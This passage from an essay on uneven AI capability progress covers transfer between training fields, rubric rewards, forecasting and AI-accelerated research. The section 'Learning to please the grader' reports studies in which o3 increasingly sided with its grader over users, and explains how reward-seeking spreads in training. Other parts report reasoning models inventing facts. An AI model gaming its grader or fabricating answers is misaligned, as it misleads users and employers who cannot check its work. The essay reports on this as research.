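The factor also depends on which models and tests an analyst includes. Zhou and colleagues point out that two earlier studies, a few months apart, found different numbers of factors (three in one and one in the other), probably because they sampled different models. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that psychologists spent decades making sure their tests covered most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI benchmarks lack such coverage.

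Component analysis measures only differences between models, which is a serious problem for the fifth explanation. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't count against a general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories. One factor could explain nearly all the differences between models without revealing anything about an ability they all lack.

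Supporters can reply that a score of zero doesn't mean no progress. In the two-skill example, the model's skill with ropes grows 16-fold in four years, but a test set at human level might show no improvement for most of that time. Easier tests, such as ropes with a single crossing, could show whether weak skills improve at the same rate as strong ones, but without them the reply is only a possibility.

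They can also point out that early language models, trained on ordinary web text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks, as one would expect in a deep world. Even in a contingent world, Epoch expects developers to keep improving models across the board for as long as they can pay for the data and computing. Progress would still be general, but it would depend on what laboratories chose to train, much as Karpathy argues.

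Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an unusual new test follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem with experiments in which they control the training.

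## Does training on checkable problems improve other abilities?

A model trained only on mathematics may also get better at tasks the training did not target, such as answering a client's letter. Researchers call this transfer. The main explanations differ on how much transfer to expect. If one underlying ability governs most of what models do, as some supporters of the fifth explanation think, mathematical training should raise that ability and improve nearly everything. If models improve mainly where a program can check their answers, the gains should stay close to the training problems, and office work should lag until someone builds training tasks for it. If missing text is the main obstacle, training should carry over to subjects that pretraining covered well but not to others.

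We can't tell from released models whether training on checkable problems improves other abilities, because developers train them on many things at once. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, though it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects progress in checkable fields to spread beyond them. He notes that developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple code, and that the models are now useful in many other fields. But developers may have achieved this by using the same method with new training tasks for each field, which would not be transfer from mathematics and code.

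### Evidence from two large models

Most controlled experiments use small models, but two Chinese developers have published results for large ones. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, was about as good as GPT-5 at reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how an AI agent built 1,827 small training environments containing 4,417 tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. In one task, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the price of the second night's hotel limits what the traveller can spend on meals.

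Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved the model's scores on three tests of tool use, even though it had never trained with the tools in them. A sister model whose agent training covered only search and code showed no such improvement. Skill therefore carried over from invented tools to real ones, but not from code to general tool use. The two models also differed in ways other than their training tasks, which may have contributed to the difference in improvement.

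Xiaomi got better results from training on code, using a model with 309 billion parameters. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments also improved the model at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. But the report also describes a "see-saw" effect, in which training one skill makes others worse. To avoid this, Xiaomi trained a separate specialist model for each field, then trained a single model to learn from all of them. The single model wrote its own answers, and the relevant specialist scored them token by token.

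Xiaomi's training method raised its model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 89.3% to 94.1% and its score on a set of real software bugs from 67.8% to 73.4%, but its creative writing score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. Xiaomi's need for specialist models also suggests that training in mathematics and code does not reliably improve every other ability.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

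With small models, researchers can train many copies and compare them. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five simulated environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, household chores described in text, and a grid world where the agent moves around and handles objects. They trained each agent, which had either 3 billion or 7 billion parameters, in one environment and then tested it in all five.

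On average across the ten agents, success rates rose by 46 percentage points in the training environment and by about three in the others. The effect on the other environments was also hard to predict. Training on search questions raised the larger model's success rate on the shopping tasks from 29% to 47%, but training in the grid world lowered it from 29% to 10%.

Skills carried over very well within a single environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's success on hard ones from 17% to 78%. Much of what the agents learned was apparently how a particular environment works, such as which actions it allows and what its responses mean. An agent trained on one company's software may therefore improve little at using another's.

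Xi and colleagues also trained agents in several environments one after another. The agents learned each new environment while losing little skill in the earlier ones. Developers can thus widen an agent's range of skills by adding environments, which fits Karpathy's view that a model's strengths depend on what laboratories choose to train.

### Training on mathematics alone

The best-known evidence for wide transfer comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by imitating worked solutions from a larger model. Each score below is the average of four tests.

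| Kind of test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but that does not match its four individual scores.)

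Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught mathematics well, but imitation more than halved scores on tasks that need little reasoning, while reinforcement learning raised them. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared more than 20 published models. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a smaller model trained to find examples that disprove false statements. The model's improvement on other mathematics tests also came from reinforcement learning, not imitation.

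Reinforcement learning probably avoids the collapse in scores seen after imitation because it trains the model on answers it wrote itself. This mostly shifts probability among words the model might already have written, such as "but" and "so" at points where the argument turns. Imitation trains the model to copy every word of someone else's solution, including words that don't help it get the right answer. Huan and colleagues confirmed that imitation changed the model's word choices more than reinforcement learning did, and that it also changed the model's internal activity more on mathematics. On tasks that need little reasoning, however, the internal change was almost the same after reinforcement learning as after imitating long solutions (36.9 and 38.2 on their measure), so that measure does not explain why only the imitation-trained model's scores collapsed.

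The gains from reinforcement learning probably overstate the transfer, because a base model has never learned to answer questions in the expected form. The largest gain outside mathematics was on a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The low starting score suggests that the base model often failed to give a usable answer. Imitation raised the score slightly more, to 68.6%. Without that test, the average gain on reasoning outside mathematics falls from 21 points to under 10, which is still a real improvement.

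Most of these experiments also use Qwen models, which can be misleading. Earlier research found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when their answers are marked randomly or incorrectly in training, while other model families improve much less. A gain that appears regardless of the marks can't have come from learning which answers were right.

### Fields that need their own training

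*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between several fields. The researchers built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They then trained base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time.

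Scores in mathematics, code and science tended to rise even when the model had trained in another field. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose much less unless the model had trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out those skills. That fits the missing-text explanation well, but nobody measured how much of each field was in the pretraining text.

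Being easy to check does not help a skill much if nobody trains the model on it, which is a problem for a simple version of the checking explanation. A zebra puzzle, for example, is a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what pet each person keeps. A program can check the answer instantly. After training on all six fields, the smaller Guru model scored 39% on these puzzles, while three models of the same size that had trained mainly on mathematics and science scored 1% or less. The test gives partial credit, so some of those three models may have scored this low simply because they failed to give an answer in the required form.

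Training a model on harder checkable problems can also weaken some of its easier skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model only on harder mathematics, its AIME score rose to 21.7%, compared with 15.8% for a copy trained on problems of mixed difficulty. But it scored only 73.1% on a set of simple programming exercises, compared with 82.3% for the copy.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 published models with the versions they had started from. On average, reinforcement learning raised the models' scores by 2.9 points in their training fields and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely. Outside their training fields, three models lost more than 20 points and one gained 24.

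Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They trained each copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in code, or in fields such as law, finance and medicine. No copy improved significantly outside its own field, though a larger Llama model trained on mathematics gained 1.4 points. Within these results, training on mathematics helped with code, but neither kind of training helped with law or medicine. Training on law and similar fields improved mathematics but made the model worse at problems in those fields.

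The difference from Huan's results may come mostly from the starting models. Huan started from a base model, which still had to learn to reason at length and to answer in the right form. Both habits help on almost any test. Hu's small model had already learned both by imitating a stronger reasoning model, so more training could add only narrower skills. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which retrained a 14-billion-parameter model on Huan's problems, also argues that the conflicting findings can be reconciled. But some transfer can still occur when the starting model is good. In Yang's comparison, models that already reasoned at length still improved at physics with very little physics training.

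### Training on conversation improves mathematics

The studies so far tested whether training on checkable problems helps with other work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also tested whether training on other work helps with checkable problems. They trained copies of a small Qwen base model on 5,000 requests each. Some copies worked on competition mathematics, and a program marked their answers. Others worked on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored their replies without using a correct answer for comparison.

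| Test | Base model | Mathematics, marked by a program | Chat, scored by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Harder mathematics (AIME) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Simple coding (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Difficult requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training did, except on the hardest problems. Better formatting explains little of this gain on MATH500, where only 1.8% of the base model's answers were correct but badly formatted. Mathematics training also improved responses to everyday requests, but by less than half as much as chat training did. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, did not close this gap, scoring 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

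When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics problems but replaced the answer-checking program with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 29.9% to 34.3%. A larger gain required training on open-ended requests as well as a reward based on more than the final answer.

Small models can make early progress in mathematics during short training runs without program-checked answers. This counts against the checking explanation, but it may not hold for longer runs. Training on program-checked answers still gave the best AIME score, and DeepSeek had to limit R1's training on a reward model to a few hundred steps because tricks began to earn reward after that. Language models also judged the two chat tests and may have favored some of the same features as the reward model. However, chat training kept its advantage when the scoring discounted length and formatting.

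### Abilities that reasoning training made worse

Training on checkable problems can also make other abilities worse. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 invented facts in 33% of its answers to a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 also got more of the questions right, because it made more claims overall. Two months later, researchers at Meta published AbstentionBench, a test that includes many questions nobody can answer from the information given. They found that reasoning training made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer.

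Pass-or-fail marking encourages this. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, a guess earns p marks on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore always pays. If the developer instead subtracts c marks for a wrong answer, a guess earns

p − c(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one mark, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three, only if it is more than 75% likely.

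OpenAI made GPT-5, released in August 2025, much more reliable than its earlier reasoning model, o3. During training, it gave GPT-5 some impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. When OpenAI tested the models on questions about charts with the pictures removed, o3 still gave confident answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI also reported that the share of false claims in answers to typical requests was 65% lower for GPT-5 than for o3. A developer can therefore reverse much of the damage to reliability by changing what it rewards, without giving up reasoning.

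Reasoning models also became worse at following instructions, but this too depends on the training method. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the score on a standard test of following instructions fell from 69% to 42% after imitation but was 70% after reinforcement learning.

Too much reasoning can make models worse at simple judgements. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0, almost 20 points below DeepSeek-V3, the comparison model without reasoning training. R1 and similar models sometimes reasoned from a small complaint in a glowing review, such as a weak subplot, to the wrong answer. On a harder task with 27 emotions to choose from, R1 did slightly better than V3.

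The film-review result is an extreme case. Four other reasoning models in the study scored 1 to 5 points below the models they came from. R1 matched V3 once the prompt included some examples, so it could evidently still do the task but approached it badly without them. Newer Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on or off, largely avoided the problem. Their film-review scores with reasoning on ranged from 0.5 points lower to 1.6 points higher than with it off.

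### How developers train on work without a single right answer

Since training on checkable problems carries over only partly, developers have looked for ways to mark other work. One is a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, which a language model uses to mark each attempt. Suppose the task is to write to a customer about a late delivery. Training works like this:

1. An expert or a model writes the rubric. It might give three marks for stating a new delivery date, two for explaining how to get a refund and one for apologising without making excuses.
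2. The model in training writes several letters, say four.
3. The judge reads each letter alongside the rubric, and sometimes a model answer, and decides which criteria it meets.
4. Software adds up the marks. The four letters might get 6, 4, 4 and 2.
5. From there the training is the same as for mathematics. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the best letter has an advantage of +1.41, the worst has −1.41 and the other two have zero. The model becomes more likely to write letters like the best one.

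A rubric can rank several imperfect letters, which a pass-or-fail check can't do. It also replaces the vague question of whether a letter is good with several narrow ones that a judge is more likely to answer correctly. But a rubric can reward only what its author thought to include, so a letter could get all six marks and still offend the customer.

Xiaomi uses detailed rubrics and reference answers to train for helpfulness and safety. To train its model to build websites, it records a video of each finished page in use and has a second model judge how the page looks and whether it works. DeepSeek trains its search agent with both rubrics and questions that have definite answers.

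Another method is to compare answers instead of marking them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes a judge that sets each reply beside a fixed reference reply. The judge, itself a reasoning model, estimates how likely the new reply is to win. Software converts the estimate into a win rate using the Bradley–Terry model, which chess ratings also rely on. If a reply has quality a and the reference has quality b, the reply wins with probability

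1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

A reply as good as the reference scores 0.5, and a reply one unit better scores 0.73. Every attempt at a request is compared with the same reference.

Published gains are modest. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a small research agent was trained to answer search questions, then tested on writing long reports of the kind a doctoral student might need. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the search questions raised its report score from 33.8 to 34.8. Adding a rubric that rewarded the agent for citing its evidence raised the score to 37.5 instead. OpenAI's research agent scored 46.5 on the same test. Another language model graded the reports, also using rubrics, so a human reader might see less improvement. Yin and colleagues report much larger gains on everyday requests, but their base model could barely hold a conversation.

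### Learning to please the grader

Some reward hacking is only a habit the model picks up from a flaw in the judge. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to long or confident replies, for instance, the model learns to write that way, and developers can correct this by fixing the judge. The problem would be harder to fix if the model learned to work out what the judge rewards and aim for that. Fixing the judge would not remove that aim, because the model would adapt to the new one.

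Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to see whether this happens. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of o3, taken from early to late in a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. For example, a model might learn that graders prefer short answers and users prefer long ones. If the researchers then swapped the two preferences, a model that aimed to please its grader would change its behaviour, while one that had picked up the habit of writing short answers would not.

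Later versions sided with the grader more often. Earlier work on the same run also found that o3 reasoned more about its grader as training went on. This evidence comes from one run at one company, but the run was part of developing a commercial model.

Nobody rewards a model for thinking about its grader, so it may be unclear why the trait should spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains it with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form,

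change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

where the covariance measures how far the trait and the reward go together. The equation does not require the trait to cause the reward. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers include some thought about the grader, and that those answers succeed 60% of the time and the rest 40% of the time. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.018, and the average reward is 0.42. After one round, the trait's share rises by 0.043, from 10% to just over 14%. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches 86% after ten rounds.

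In the paper's artificial experiment, a trait that did not affect the reward still spread when it tended to appear in good answers, and declined when it tended to appear in bad ones. The equation's predictions closely matched the results. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread.

More varied training may make the problem worse. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

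To see why, suppose a trick that works in only one environment becomes 1.5 times as common, relative to the alternatives, with each round of training there. Thinking about the grader helps in every environment, but becomes only 1.1 times as common each round. After 100 rounds in a single environment, the trick is far more common. If the developer instead divides the 100 rounds evenly among 20 environments, each environment's trick is reinforced for only five rounds and becomes about eight times as common. Thinking about the grader is reinforced in all 100 rounds and becomes almost 14,000 times as common.

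*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a similar toy model, adds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, if the training is varied enough. In that model, the variety needed grows as a power of how rare the behaviour is.

Varied training favours skills that help in every environment, which include both checking one's work and guessing what the grader wants. It is therefore the most promising way to make a model more broadly capable, but it also makes the model more attentive to its grader. This complicates the evidence on transfer, because a model that is good at guessing what a grader wants will do well on many new tests. Its scores would suggest a general ability, yet it could still do poor work for an employer who has no grader and doesn't notice the mistakes.

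### An experiment that could decide the matter

Training on checkable problems clearly improves reasoning in related fields and sometimes improves everyday conversation, so the gains extend beyond tasks a program can check. But they shrink quickly in unfamiliar software, unfamiliar puzzles and open-ended work, which suggests that these tasks don't all depend on a single ability. Cheng and colleagues' results across six fields suggest that pretraining helps determine where the gains occur. However, none of the controlled experiments used a model nearly as strong as those that proved theorems in 2026, and transfer may grow with scale.

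A laboratory could test this by training copies of one strong model that already follows instructions, so that gains from learning the answer format would not be mistaken for transfer. It would train one copy only on mathematics and code, and another on a wide mixture that included office work graded with rubrics. A control copy would receive random grades, to show how much improvement comes from training of any kind. The laboratory would use the same amount of computing for each copy and test them all at several points during training.

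The tests would have to be whole jobs in software that no copy had trained on. Experienced professionals would judge the results, since a model judge might share the biases of the one used in training. They would not know which copy had produced each result. The instructions for half the jobs would mention that someone would grade the work. A copy that did much better on those jobs than on the rest would have learned partly to please its grader.

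If the mathematics copy kept improving at office work as fast as the mixture copy, that would be very strong evidence for general progress. If it levelled off while the mixture copy kept improving, the lag in office work would come mainly from which tasks laboratories can mark and choose to train on. To test the missing-text explanation as well, the laboratory would need to search its pretraining data and check whether the mathematics copy improved most at the jobs that the data described best.

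## Forecasting which capabilities come next

A good explanation of why models learned to prove theorems before they could reliably process invoices should also help predict what they will learn next. People have been forecasting the order in which AI will gain abilities for at least a decade, with mixed results.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. The median forecast for folding laundry as well and as fast as a worker in a clothes shop was under six years, or about 2022. For publishable mathematical research it was about 43 years, or 2059. The researchers had the order wrong. In 2026 AI was proving famous theorems, while robots still failed at most household tasks. The forecasts for language were much better. The median for writing a good high-school essay was about 2026, and ChatGPT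 could do that a few years earlier.

Anyone who forecasts AI progress by how hard people find each task will expect AI to do laundry before mathematics, a mistake that knowing Moravec's paradox should help prevent. AI researchers in 2016 knew about the paradox, but it doesn't seem to have improved their forecasts.

A later forecasting exercise went wrong in a similar direction. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022. Progress fell short of the forecast only on the benchmark for robustness, which tested whether an image classifier still works after someone has altered the picture slightly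 to fool it.

These forecasters underestimated reasoning and overestimated one kind of reliability, though four benchmarks over one year is a small sample. Minerva also supports the missing-text explanation. Google trained it on a large amount of mathematical writing, without reinforcement learning on checked answers, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem.

Forecasters also underestimated how soon an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. In February 2022 two well-known writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed publicly about the chance of this happening by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, but an AI won gold in July 2025.

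Forecasts about useful work have more often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast of Olympiad gold by 2025 as a hit and the forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. The site had settled only five forecasts by September 2026, and it picks the most publicized ones, so its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

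OpenAI made a forecast of order itself. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a scale with five levels:

1. Chatbots
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate
3. Agents, which can act for a user over several days
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things
5. Organisations, which can do all the work of one

Reasoners did come before agents. OpenAI released o1 two months later, and good coding agents took at least another year. But innovators appeared before agents had matured. A model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026, while in October OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

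The Navier–Stokes solution depended on agents of a kind. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) says that 10,000 of them worked on it for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens. Patel estimates that a person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to get through as much. Most of the agents could fail, since one valid proof was enough. OpenAI's capability scale had no level for agents that can make discoveries but aren't reliable enough to run payroll.

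The forecast that best anticipated this was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario that ends with superhuman AI. In the scenario, the agents of mid-2025 are impressive in selected examples "but in practice unreliable", while coding and research agents have already begun to change those professions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, which seems fair even though they were grading their own forecast.

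The scenario's dates were less accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In the scenario, models fixed 85% of a standard set of software bugs by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Progress on bug fixes was slower than the forecasters had expected even though they are among the easiest work to check automatically.

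### Five rules and five cases

Each of the five explanations implies a rule for forecasting. The table applies these rules to five kinds of work. "Early" and "late" compare the kinds of work with each other and are not dates.

| Rule | AI research | Choosing good mathematical questions | Editing video for a client | Running a small business | Household robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking: early if a program can score attempts and laboratories train on them | Early | Late | Late | Late | Middle |
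| Missing text: early if people have written down how they do it | Early | Middle | Late | Middle | Late |
| Learning on the job: early if the task comes with everything needed to do it | Late | Early | Late | Late | Middle |
| Time to reliability: early if one success among many failures is enough | Early | Early | Middle | Late | Late |
| General progress: early if people are not very good at it either | Early | Early | Middle | Middle | Late |
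| Do the rules disagree? | Yes | Yes, the most | Hardly | A little | A little |

Supporters of an explanation might fill in some cells differently. Household robotics is "middle" on the checking rule because a camera can tell whether a robot has folded a shirt, but practice with real shirts is slow. Running a small business gives a very clear score, profit, but only after months. It is "middle" for general progress because people do it badly enough that many small businesses close within a few years.

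Posing good mathematical questions is the best test of the checking and general-progress explanations. No program can mark such questions, so if the checking explanation is right, models should learn to pose them late. But very few people can pose good questions, and a model could be useful here without being reliable, because a mathematician could ask it for a hundred questions and throw away 99. If models start to pose questions that mathematicians drop their own work to answer, and nobody has found a way to reward that skill in training, the checking explanation will have failed an important test. The general-progress explanation will have failed one if models can prove almost anything put to them in 2028 but still pose dull questions.

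For AI research, the learning rule gives a different forecast from the other four. A researcher relies on months of experience with one laboratory's code and its failed experiments. If agents with fixed parameters come to lead research projects from start to finish, learning on the job matters less than its supporters thought, at least for this kind of work.

Video editing is a poor test of the five rules because three predict that it will come late and none predicts that it will come early. Finding out which remedy works would be more informative. If detailed marking by expert editors worked, that would support the checking explanation. If recordings of editors at work did, that would support the missing-text explanation, and an agent that improved just by making more videos for the same client would support the third. A paid advertisement in the notes to Patel's September interview offers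 a small sign of progress. It says that xAI's Grok Bot helps produce his show's videos and has learned the team's preferences. But the job it describes is animating websites, and two months later Patel still said that GPT-6 could not be his video editor.

### Patel's argument that AI research is like mathematics

The main dispute at the end of 2026 is about the first column of the table, AI research. If AI systems learn to do AI research early and then build systems that can do everything else, the order in which the other capabilities arrive might not matter for long.

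Patel (2026) shortens his timeline for superintelligence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. By November he thought AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and that it would match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He still thinks, as he did in 2025, that models are poor at learning on the job, but he now expects automated research to fix that weakness along with the others.

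Patel starts from how quickly models progressed in mathematics, from unreliable sums in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Models are best at well-defined problems that reward persistence and a knowledge of many fields. Patel thinks this strength is worth even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so settling hundreds of minor conjectures is of limited value to them. An AI company mostly wants to know which training recipe gives a better model, and doesn't much care why, so working through hundreds of possible recipes would be very valuable to it.

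Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Many people had already noticed that attention, one of its main components, made training easier to spread across many chips and helped a model connect distant parts of a text. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have combined the components two years earlier. On this view, researchers have yet to try many combinations of existing ideas.

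In the last step, AI capabilities extend from AI research to everything else. Patel considers GPT-6 a narrow intelligence too, but he expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. This would produce systems as broadly capable as people, because improvements in learning methods tend to be general. For example, Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

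The historical examples only partly support this last step. The transformer spread to many fields, but people in each field had to collect data and build tests for it. The same may be true of reasoning models, because a better learning method makes it easier to train a model for a new kind of work, but people still have to supply the data and tests.

### Whether choosing the measure is the hard part

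In a related objection on X, Cindy Wu argued that someone has to define a measure that a model can't game before the model can improve on it. Wu thought that turning vague aims into such measures was most of the work of building general AI, and that Patel had skipped this work by saying that AI would automate the data.

Patel replied that good general measures already exist. In pretraining, researchers hold back some text and see how well the model predicts it. This is the penalty that training reduces anyway, and a computer can calculate it exactly. He also suggested measures that don't depend on any particular training method:

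- how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen
- how quickly a model trained only on text from before 1700 works out general relativity
- how many open mathematical problems it can solve

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so an automated AI researcher presumably could too.

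This is a good reply for pretraining, but it is weaker for the abilities that lag. A model could get much better at predicting text on average without anyone learning whether it can tell that a client is unhappy, because very little text depends on that. Much of the progress since 2024 has also come from reinforcement learning, where tasks need graders. The people who build those tasks told Barber and Denain that loopholes in graders were a constant problem and that expert contractors were hard to manage. Public pretraining data can't show whether an AI researcher could do without the experts.

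Of Patel's three measures, the unfamiliar video game comes closest to answering Wu. It rewards the quick learning that models lack, and new games keep coming out, so developers can't prepare for all of them.

### Ord on asking the right questions

Patel's essay also answers Ord, who argued in August 2026 that proof is only one part of mathematics and that AI had shown little sign of the part he considers more important. His point is about search. If a line in a journal holds 80 characters chosen from 40 symbols, there are 40^80, or about 10^128, possible lines. A machine that settled one statement every microsecond would get through about 3 × 10^27 of them before the last stars burned out, and almost everything it proved would be worthless.

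Being able to judge how interesting a question is would not be enough either, because there is only time to look at a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Mathematicians somehow come up with good questions without generating the bad ones first.

Ord adds a way to measure how much of a result is already in the question. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss. So if a theorem takes n bits to write down, the question "is this true?" already contains at least n − 1 of them. For a theorem of 400 bits, whoever asked the question supplied at least 399. This measures how much of the final statement the question contains, not how hard it was to ask or answer, since a one-bit answer can take centuries to find. But it shows how much mathematicians had already done by posing the Navier–Stokes problem before a model solved it.

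Models have little to learn this skill from, since it has no benchmark, no reward and no good training data. Ord allows that they might have picked it up as a side effect of reading mathematics or learning to prove things. Any reward would also come very slowly, because it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one, a point from Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos.

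Inventing new fields of mathematics is a still harder case. Ord notes that someone could have explained the ideas behind higher-dimensional and curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took two thousand years to think of them. He does not rule out AI inventing new fields, and says it might happen very quickly. Litt, however, said in an interview with Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could remain uneven for a long time.

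Patel accepts Ord's description but draws the opposite lesson from it. Since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, Patel reasons, perhaps it can also find a better training recipe without asking them.

But AI research has its own search problem, because there are many possible changes to a training recipe and testing one properly can take a large training run. Lean, by contrast, can check most steps of a proof in seconds. Bad guesses waste more time and compute than in mathematics, so good judgement about what to try matters more. The evidence on models' judgement is discouraging for Patel. OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents' research judgement, and when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. People can supply the judgement for now, in which case AI would make the research much faster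 but not automate it.

### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on this. A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main findings.

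| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks? | About twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| What does the main benchmark index show? | Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How much does that depend on the method? | Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including all developers' models gives 1.4 |
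| How much of the speedup is due to AI? | Probably most of it, perhaps 80%, with a lot of uncertainty |
| Can AI do the most important parts of model training alone? | Not yet, though researchers saw "signs of life" |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. But readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

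The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Mowshowitz also puts the finding several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, whereas in February Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged this same measure to be behind that schedule.

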